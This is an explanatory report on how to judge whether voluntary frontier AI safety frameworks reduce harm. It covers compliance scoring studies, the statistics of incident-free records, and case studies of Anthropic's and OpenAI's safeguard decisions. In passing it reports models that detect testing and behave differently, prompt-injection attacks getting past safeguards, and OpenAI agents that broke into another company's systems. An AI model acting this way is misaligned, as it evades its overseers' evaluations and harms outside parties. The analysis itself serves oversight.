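# Evidence standards for voluntary AI safety frameworks

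## What a voluntary AI safety framework claims, and what could count as evidence

A voluntary AI safety framework is a set of safety commitments, written by a company or a government, that an organisation adopts without being legally required to. The best-known kind is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) sets out how it will test those models for severe risks and what it will do if a test result crosses a stated threshold. The risks are mostly help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models acting without human direction. Developers and governments adopted these frameworks without first comparing outcomes with and without them. Whether the frameworks reduce harm is still an open question, and people disagree about what evidence would settle it.

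Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It developed the policy with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Before the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged other companies to publish their own policies. It also described practices that firms may follow, including testing models, securing trained models, and planning how to manage risk as capability grows.

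The commitments became collective in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen organisations had agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. In the extreme, a signatory must not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Signatories also promise to be open about how they carry this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The European Union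 and California have since written parts of this into law, but companies are still making new voluntary promises. Six signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September 2026, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks rest on conditional promises. For example, if tests indicate that a model could help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer promises to tighten security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, calls these if-then commitments. They usually include a threshold, a test, a safeguard, a decision and some disclosure. METR counted how many of the twelve policies included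 some form of each.

| Part | What the developer writes down | Policies with it, of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The level of capability that would pose a severe risk without new safeguards | 9 |
| Test | How often to test | 9 |
| Test | How to avoid underestimating what the model can do | 7 |
| Safeguard | Protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | 11 |
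| Safeguard | Limits on misuse once the model is in use | 12 |
| Decision | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Decision | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Disclosure | Oversight inside or outside the company (METR's nearest category, which it calls accountability) | 12 |

A count like this records that a passage exists, but passages under the same heading can differ widely. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta's policy rules out releasing a model at its "high" level and stops development at "critical". NVIDIA's assigns a risk score from one to five, which largely determines how much paperwork a model needs and who must approve it. xAI ties its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. The policies also change. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy, the one METR counted, in February 2026 and had revised the replacement four times when METR's *Published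 company policies* listed version 3.4.

### From adoption to less harm

A framework reduces harm only if a developer adopts it, staff carry it out, and the company behaves differently as a result. The changed behaviour must then lower the hazard, meaning a model's capacity to contribute to harm, and the lower hazard must lead to less actual harm. Evidence that one of these steps happened does not show that the next one did.

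The *International AI Safety Report* update on safeguards from November 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put extra protections on new models that year, after their own pre-release tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. All three companies had adopted frameworks, but the evidence that they carried out the promised steps comes largely from their own reports. It is harder to say whether the frameworks changed their behaviour. A company with such test results might have added the same protections out of fear of lawsuits or bad press, but without a framework it might never have run the tests. Even if the protections worked perfectly, nobody knows whether any user would otherwise have built a weapon.

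The links can fail separately. Companies kept their 2023 promises to the White House unevenly, and the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues found few outside checks on whether developers comply with their current frameworks. Most of the frameworks are new, little information is public and no standard external audit exists. Compliance may also mean little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most developers attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps such as pausing development. A developer can comply with such a clause whatever it does, so its compliance doesn't show that the clause changed anything.

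A company can change its behaviour at real expense and still barely reduce the hazard because its safeguard is weak. It can also reduce the hazard from its own model while an attacker switches to someone else's. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A safeguard on a closed model may therefore delay a given misuse by months rather than prevent it, though that delay could still be valuable.

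Doubt accumulates with each link in the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer knows a developer has adopted a framework and is 80% confident of each of the four later links, given that the ones before it hold. Her confidence that the whole chain holds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. This is not her confidence that the framework does any good at all, because it might also work by another route, such as giving a government information that it acts on. A framework could also have a harmful effect. Several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues point out that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

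### Kinds of evidence

Outcome data, which are counts or rates of the harm a framework is meant to prevent, bear directly on the last link. A rate is the count divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven for cars or developer-years (one developer operating for one year) for AI. A falling rate does not show what caused the fall. Counts of severe AI harms are poor, partly because few systems exist for reporting incidents. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also points to the difficulty of assessing improbable, very damaging events.

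People therefore rely on proxies that are easier to count than the harm, such as policies published, practices adopted and tests passed. The frameworks also depend on proxies. In the scheme that Stelling and colleagues use, a "key risk indicator" is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a "key control indicator" is one for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach a matching one. The scheme is sound if someone has established that the indicators track the harm, but in most cases nobody has. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading frameworks with international risk-management standards and found that the frameworks often don't state how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and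 behave differently, so a good score may not carry over to ordinary use.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring "harmful capability uplift" as a better proxy. This is how much better people do at a malicious task with a frontier model than with existing public tools. In a controlled experiment, researchers would give volunteers a harmless stand-in task and compare those who have the model with those who do not. The paper judges existing studies too sparse and too inconsistent in method to inform policy with confidence, and it calls for work connecting the stand-in tasks to real threats. Uplift studies also measure the effect of the model without measuring how much the framework reduces it.

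The word "counterfactual" has different meanings when assessing a model and when assessing a framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its "high" biological threshold at meaningful "counterfactual assistance" to a novice, relative to the tools available in 2021. This compares a person with the model to the same person without it. Judging a framework requires asking what would have happened to the same developer, with the same models and rivals, had it never adopted the framework. No one can observe that, so evaluators usually estimate it from a comparison group of similar organisations, products or periods without the framework.

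The estimate is more reliable when the comparison group closely resembles the organisations that joined. When organisations choose whether to join, those that do probably already differed from the rest, so the difference in results mixes the effect of joining with the effect of those prior differences. This bias is called self-selection. A developer with a large security team may find a framework easy to adopt and would have had fewer breaches anyway, which makes the framework look more effective than it is. Conversely, developers with the most capable models have the most reason to write a framework and the most that can go wrong, so a naive comparison could make a useful framework look harmful. Assigning the framework by lottery removes self-selection, which is the main reason researchers in many fields prefer randomised trials. Where a lottery is impossible, they can adjust for the differences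 they have measured, but they have to assume that the unmeasured ones are small.

A case report describes a single event or decision. One well-documented case can establish that something is possible, such as a company holding back a model or a safeguard failing. It cannot show how often this happens, and it seldom settles what would have happened otherwise. If the explanation in a case report has not been tested, the report is an anecdote. The selection of cases can also be biased, because a developer has every reason to publicise a decision that reflects well on it.

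Tests of single safeguards come much closer to experiments, since testers attack the safeguard and count the successes. The November 2025 update gives developers' own figures for prompt injection, the use of inputs crafted to get round a model's safeguards. The success rate fell slightly across models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Such results provide a fair amount of evidence about one safeguard on one model against one set of attackers. They depend heavily on who attacks, with what instructions, and for how many rounds, and a team that finds no flaw may just have lacked time or access.

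Evidence about single safeguards does not establish how well the whole framework works, because attackers can design an attack to break each layer of defence in turn. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite shows this working against systems with several layers. If three layers each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through. Against attacks designed to break every layer, the layers do not fail independently, so that estimate is far too low.

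A structured argument, of which the safety case is the formal version, states a claim about safety and the evidence for each step. Critics can see which assumption the conclusion depends on, but the argument is no substitute for a measurement that no one has made. Expert judgement can be used where measurements are missing. Experts are useful for spotting missing precautions or ranking hazards, but they learn to estimate probabilities from feedback, and there is none for catastrophes that have never happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, looked at 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management. Bengio and colleagues summarise its finding that most combine numerical measures with expert judgement, while few systematically check whether the controls they document correspond to real-world outcomes.

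### Why no one has run a trial of a whole framework

No comparative trial of a whole framework is publicly known, and the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues describes the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain. The lack of trials may be partly due to neglect, but even a developer or government that wanted to run one would find it hard.

To begin with, there are very few developers. Suppose all twelve with published policies had agreed in advance to a lottery, with six adopting a framework and six going without, and three of the six without a framework then suffered a serious event while none of the others did. If the framework did nothing, and three of the twelve companies were going to have an event anyway, all three would land in the group without it about 9% of the time (20 of the 220 possible combinations). Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, so the trial would have failed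 to show an effect. The policies also differ so much that the six frameworks would not be the same treatment.

Without random assignment, a researcher might use developers that adopted frameworks late as a comparison group for those that adopted early. The Seoul commitments made this difficult by giving all signatories the same deadline. More than half of the frameworks known in November 2025 had appeared that year, so there was little time when some developers had one and others did not. Comparing the industry before and after 2025 is no better, because models, users and attackers all changed over the same period.

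A trial also assumes that what happens to one participant does not depend on what another received, but one developer's framework can affect the harm done with another developer's model. If a developer with a framework turns away an attacker who then succeeds with a competitor's model, the trial records a harm in the comparison group and none in the framework group. The framework then appears to have prevented a harm that it only displaced. Developers also copy one another's safeguards, which would make the comparison group safer and hide some of the framework's benefit.

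The hazard also changes with every model, whereas a drug trial tests a fixed compound. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which covers AI systems in general, warns that such systems have no "final version" to validate against. The frameworks keep changing too, so a three-year trial would assess rules and models that had already been replaced.

The severe events at issue are also, hopefully, rare. Aviation and nuclear power improved by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI can rely on this, partly because some of the harms could be irreversible or global. Waiting for enough catastrophes to make a comparison is not a reasonable plan. Developers will more likely cite the absence of catastrophes as evidence, and a simple calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

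### What a clean record can show

Suppose that each unit of exposure carries the same small probability *p* of a severe event, and that the units are independent of one another. The probability of getting through *n* units with no event at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high enough *p* would make a clean record surprising. The conventional 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

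(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

According to the statistical rule of three, if no event occurs in *n* units of exposure, the data rule out rates above about 3/*n* at the 95% level, but not lower rates.

If six AI developers had each operated under a framework for three years without a severe event, the record would cover 18 developer-years. The same rule would put the upper limit at 3/18, or about one event in six developer-years (the exact formula gives 15% a year, against 17% from the approximation). At that rate, the six companies together would have one severe event a year on average. No one would call that safe, yet the clean record barely rules it out. If the rate were one in twenty, the companies would still have about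 a 40% chance of going three years without a severe event.

Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a thousand requires the limit 3/*n* to fall to 1/1,000. That means *n* must be 3,000 developer-years without an event, or 500 years for six developers.

A clean record only puts an upper limit on the rate with the framework in place. To show that the framework lowered the rate, one also needs to know the rate without it. If that rate were one in a hundred per developer-year, it would take 300 developer-years without an incident, or 50 years for six companies, to show at the 95% level that the rate with the framework was lower. But nobody knows the rate without a framework, and developers without frameworks may have clean records too.

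Even these discouraging figures depend on assumptions that make the record look better. The rule assumes a constant rate. If models grow more dangerous each year, years without an event on weaker models provide little evidence about current ones, and only the developer-years that involved comparable systems should count toward the 18. The rule also assumes that developers' records are independent, which is doubtful because developers use similar training methods and safeguards, and an attack that works on one model may work on several. Six companies that share a weakness provide closer to one observation than six. Finally, the calculation includes only events that come to light. If half of them stay hidden, the upper limit doubles from one in six to one in three.

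## Whether AI developers keep their commitments: the scoring studies

Because outcome data is so scarce, researchers have mostly studied whether developers keep their promises. They break the promises into small questions, look for public evidence on each and add up the points. The scores are proxy measures. They can show that a company neglected something it promised, but they are much weaker evidence that keeping a promise made anyone safer.

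### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models (have people attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect their model weights. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark the origin of AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House neither set up a way to monitor these promises nor defined what would count as keeping one.

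Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. For each company, the team searched documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and excluded leaks, press coverage and outside analysis. A company earned one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

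OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average company earned slightly more than half of the points. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every kind of risk listed in the commitments.

The companies did worst on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues report that 11 of the 16 scored zero, but they give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has zero in their text and full marks in their table. Three yes-or-no judgements about one company therefore moved the industry average by six points.

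A zero on weight security means that the team found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to withhold details of their defences that would help a thief. Some signatories also train few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. But at least one company had published something on each of the three indicators, and Wang and colleagues argue that the rest could disclose more without weakening their security.

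High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92% on marking the origin of AI-generated content, but half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and they got most of their points because they had nothing to mark. The other half averaged 84%, which is still the best result on any commitment.

### Why Forum members score higher

The six highest scores all went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Every member scored at least 60%, and their average was 74%, compared with 41% for the ten other signatories. The Forum may well help companies keep their commitments, since it publishes technical reports meant partly to help with compliance, but the same gap could appear even if the Forum had no effect.

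Part of the gap comes from the scoring itself. One indicator gives a point to companies that belong to a body that shares information about risks, and most companies that earned the point did so through Forum membership. One point out of 30 is worth 3.3 percentage points, so this indicator accounts for at most a tenth of the 34-percentage-point gap.

The differences between the companies probably matter more. All six members train large general-purpose models, and the commitments fit that business well. The other signatories include Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, which mostly sell software. A company with a frontier model and a large safety team would probably have red-teamed its models even if it had not joined.

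Forum membership also overlaps almost completely with early signing. All six members were among the seven companies that signed in July 2023. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, but one company is too few to separate the effect of the Forum from that of whatever led companies to sign early. The July group averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. This kind of self-selection could also explain the Forum members' scores.

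A better test would compare companies' scores before and after they joined. If the Forum helps, Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, should have improved afterwards by more than similar companies that stayed out. Wang and colleagues scored every company once, so their data cannot show whether this happened. Researchers who studied chemical plants had records on both members and non-members of a voluntary programme, so they could measure self-selection.

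A more basic limit of the study as an evaluation of the White House commitments is that it has no comparison group, because all 16 companies had signed. OpenAI's score of 83% reflects what the company had disclosed, and would be the same whether the pledge had caused all of that conduct or none of it.

### What twelve frameworks commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the AI risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve published frontier safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers finding the ways a model could cause harm, including those nobody has thought of yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will tolerate and which measurable thresholds follow from that. Risk treatment covers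 safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them.

Scores on each criterion range from 0% to 100%. For example, a bare mention gets 10%, and a structured approach with important gaps gets 50%. Anthropic had the highest total at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

| Dimension | Median | Highest score by one company | Best practices of all twelve combined |
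|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

For the last column, Stelling and colleagues combined the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion. Their abstract gives 51% as the total for a company that adopts every leading practice of its peers, but their results section gives 54%. The 54% appears to be correct, because it is the average of the four figures in the table. Replacing the table's 39% for risk analysis with 28%, as their summary does, produces the 51%, and 28% is also OpenAI's own score in that dimension. Either total is about three times the median.

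This is a useful answer to a company that calls stronger commitments impractical, because a competitor has already put each of them in writing. It doesn't show that one company could carry out all of them together. Even the combined framework would leave large gaps, since none of the twelve frameworks commits its developer to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

The scores measure only what a company promises in its framework. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, for instance, but Stelling and colleagues did not credit such work unless the framework included it, because it might have been a one-off experiment. A company can also get credit for a promise it does not keep. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. A careful company can therefore score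 below a careless one that wrote a better framework.

The criteria also test whether a commitment is present, with little regard to its quality. A developer could earn credit for having a threshold even if it were set so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between the median and the best practices could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk. That assumption is reasonable, but grading the frameworks' text cannot test it.

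### The AI Safety Index

Expert reviewers decide the grades in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) without a fixed formula. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its fourth and latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. They then gave the evidence to seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. The experts graded the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

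Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies had no framework of their own to grade.

The reviewers complained mainly that little in the frameworks is binding. Few thresholds are numerical, so outsiders cannot tell what test result would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group, and the reviewers found no defined decision-maker at xAI. They also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

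Despite this criticism, Anthropic's grade for frameworks went up. It had received a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and by the summer the company had a more detailed framework with a weaker promise to pause. One reviewer thought that weakening the promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Whether the higher grade is fair depends on how much a promise to pause matters compared with better definitions and outside reviews. For the most severe risks, it could matter more than everything else in the document, but an average across indicators and reviewers doesn't show that trade-off.

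The Index comes closest to outcome data in its domain on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, reported incidents and how companies responded to them. xAI failed this domain, partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of minors. A grade should reflect such incidents, but the Index does not adjust them for how much each company's models are used, which puts the companies with the most users at a disadvantage. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm.

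### How much the scores depend on the scorers

The two scorers of the White House commitments gave the same initial answer on 363 of 480 pairs, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. With only two possible answers, though, scorers will often agree by luck. Suppose that each had awarded points at random for 53% of the pairs, which is about the share that earned a point in the end. They would both have awarded a point 0.53² of the time and both withheld it 0.47² of the time, so they would have agreed on about 50% of pairs. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, asks how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

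(0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

By this rough estimate, the scorers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect, which statisticians usually call moderate. Each of the 117 disputed pairs received a final score after discussion, but another team might have scored many of them differently. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments themselves. It is hard to say what would count as "protecting children". They gave Meta that point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

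Stelling and colleagues did not score independently in this way. One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. Reviewers who see someone else's score first may stay close to it. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati technology company, write the framework that came third. The criteria derive from a scheme one co-author had proposed. The team discloses its role at G42 and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

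The choice of weights can matter more than any single score. Meta comes fourth of twelve when the four dimensions are weighted equally, but it would come second if only risk identification and risk analysis counted, and eighth if only treatment and governance did. Nobody has data on which dimension prevents more harm, so we have no empirical basis for preferring one of these rankings. The project AI Lab Watch, which scored a broader range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%.

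Letter grades also add some noise. OpenAI's overall score in the AI Safety Index fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the two latest editions, which the summary table shows as a drop from C+ to C. The results section of the same edition still gives OpenAI a C+. A change of 0.03 is trivial, especially since a new reviewer had joined the panel and the institute had added two indicators. Two of the index's older indicators are debatable measures of safety. Companies get credit on one for answering the institute's survey, and on the other for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

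All three projects rely on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume official reports are truthful because it cannot verify them. A company's score can therefore change when it improves its website or follows legal advice to say less, even if its safety practices stay the same.

None of the scores excludes practices that a company would have adopted without the pledge. Wang and colleagues searched for evidence from the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed and eighteen months before Apple did. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which any company selling a product would want to do. To attribute a practice to a pledge, researchers would need to know when the practice began and whether similar companies that hadn't signed adopted it at the same time. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies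 report what they did about each commitment within a set period, such as six months after making it, partly to show what they changed.

### The governments' own frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. NIST encourages users to check periodically whether the framework has improved their ability to manage those risks, and left its own evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work. Wang and colleagues, who discuss the framework alongside other voluntary and mandatory policies, found little empirical evidence about the strengths or weaknesses of either approach, partly because the policies were so new.

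In 2023, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima process. Organisations can report on how they meet its 11 commitments. The OECD published a comparison of the first reports, from the 20 organisations mentioned earlier, in September 2025. Few of these organisations systematically check their controls against real-world outcomes, so their reports can show little about how well the controls work. The reports do follow a common format, which could make later changes in practice easier to see.

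### The case for scoring

Scoring is useful even if it cannot measure harm. Before anyone checked, the public had little beyond the companies' own accounts, some of which claimed more than the evidence supported. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, as evidence that it had kept a commitment, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the bounty covered its AI systems. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that promised at Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so. They also note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final framework, released a month after the model, no longer had them.

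A company's clear failure to carry out a safeguard is stronger evidence than a high score, because a safeguard that was never carried out cannot have reduced harm, while one that exists may not have worked.

Supporters also argue that scores put pressure on companies to improve, and there is some evidence for this from outside AI safety. A study cited by Wang and colleagues drew on interviews with companies and civil society groups about a long-running index of technology firms' respect for human rights. It found that the index gave campaigners information they could use. The AI scores also receive press coverage. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the summer Index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

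It is less clear whether developers respond to being scored. Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) reported that five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in December 2025. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had responded before, did not. Results from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score how much developers disclose, are also mixed. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies, so the fall may be due as much to changes in the index as to changes in what developers disclose. Researchers have begun to test responsiveness more directly by following what a developer does after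 outsiders report a specific problem.

Pressure could also raise companies' scores more than it improves their conduct. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public grading may encourage companies to write strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Grading companies' practices as well as their written commitments makes this harder, but only if someone outside the company can see those practices.

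The scores don't settle whether the frameworks are effective, which Bengio and colleagues judged uncertain in 2026. Their report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may lock in ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Repeated scoring with fixed criteria could make the wait more useful by recording when each developer adopted a practice and which developers went without it, since anyone comparing outcomes later would need both.

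## What single incidents and decisions show about AI frameworks

Scores show whether a company did something, but not when or why it decided to. Accounts of single decisions and accidents can supply some of that information. Most of these accounts come from the developers themselves, who have an interest in how they appear, so it helps to ask what else could explain the same facts and which documents would show which explanation is right.

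### Stricter protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the safeguards its policy called AI Safety Level 3. Under level 2, which had covered all its earlier models, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protected their weights from opportunistic thieves. Level 3 added classifiers, which are separate systems that screen users' messages and the model's answers, along with more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

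Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need level 3. The policy required level 3 unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so uncertainty was enough to require it. However, Anthropic also described applying level 3 as a precaution that the policy allowed. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had developed the classifiers to comply with the policy, which gives the policy a larger role than the earlier description did.

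Fear of lawsuits or bad press could also explain the classifiers, but the models' system card, Anthropic's version of a model card, contains some evidence against this. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and left it at level 2. An assessment of each model's capabilities would explain this difference in treatment, which a general fear of bad press doesn't. Still, a careful company might put its most expensive protections on its strongest model even without a written policy.

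The order of events supports Anthropic's account a little more. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started work on level 3 when its newest model did not yet need it, because it expected that a later one might. A written standard gave staff something to build towards. But the company was also revising that standard, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect only eight days before it activated level 3. If the revision fitted the requirements to the safeguards that were ready, the safeguards also shaped the policy. Dated drafts of the policy and the documents in which managers approved the classifiers would show whether the revised requirements or the safeguards came first, and what reasons the managers gave.

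The safeguards also covered less than the announcement suggested. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the roughly 133 million conversations with Anthropic's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The article drew on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The policy may have led Anthropic to build the classifiers, but it did not get the company to run them on all conversations.

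### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" designations

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 and has two main thresholds, High and Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a watchdog group promptly accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments by leaving out required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. According to a later summary in Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework called for those safeguards only if High capability came "in conjunction with" an ability to work unaided for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. OpenAI's test results on that ability, with their dates, would help settle who was right. The framework's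 wording was unclear enough that two groups of informed readers could disagree about whether a safeguard had been triggered.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security controls, and its framework had guided similar steps for biology in June 2025. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation, its first, and restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

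In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That was embarrassing enough that OpenAI might have tightened its controls in August even without a framework.

### Testing the claim by process tracing

Process tracing is a method for judging a causal claim about a single case. The investigator works out what evidence each explanation predicts and then looks for it. Some evidence must be present if the claim is true. Political scientists call checking for this evidence a hoop test, and a claim that fails it is rejected. Evidence that would be unlikely if the claim were false is called a smoking gun.

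Bayes' rule shows why the two tests are useful in different ways. Suppose an investigator is initially 50% confident in a claim. After she finds a piece of evidence, her confidence is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the sum of its probabilities if the claim is true and if it is false. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence after finding it | Confidence after failing to find it |
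|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

Passing a hoop test adds little support for a claim, but failing one nearly rules it out. Finding smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a claim, while not finding it weakens the claim only slightly. In both tests, missing evidence counts against the claim only if the investigator would have heard about it had it existed.

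The Critical finding under OpenAI's framework could have caused only some of the restrictions of August 2026. For the finding to have caused a measure, OpenAI must have adopted the measure after the finding and applied it to models that the finding concerned. The pause on parts of the Astra work meets both conditions, but several other measures do not, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the July intrusion, well before the finding, the company stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also began to require monitoring of training and tests with tools for every model as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated Sol only High, so the Critical finding cannot account for that rule.

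The reason for the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model is rewarded for success, is less clear. In its August post, OpenAI cited both the intrusion and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, while in September it wrote that the pause followed the intrusion.

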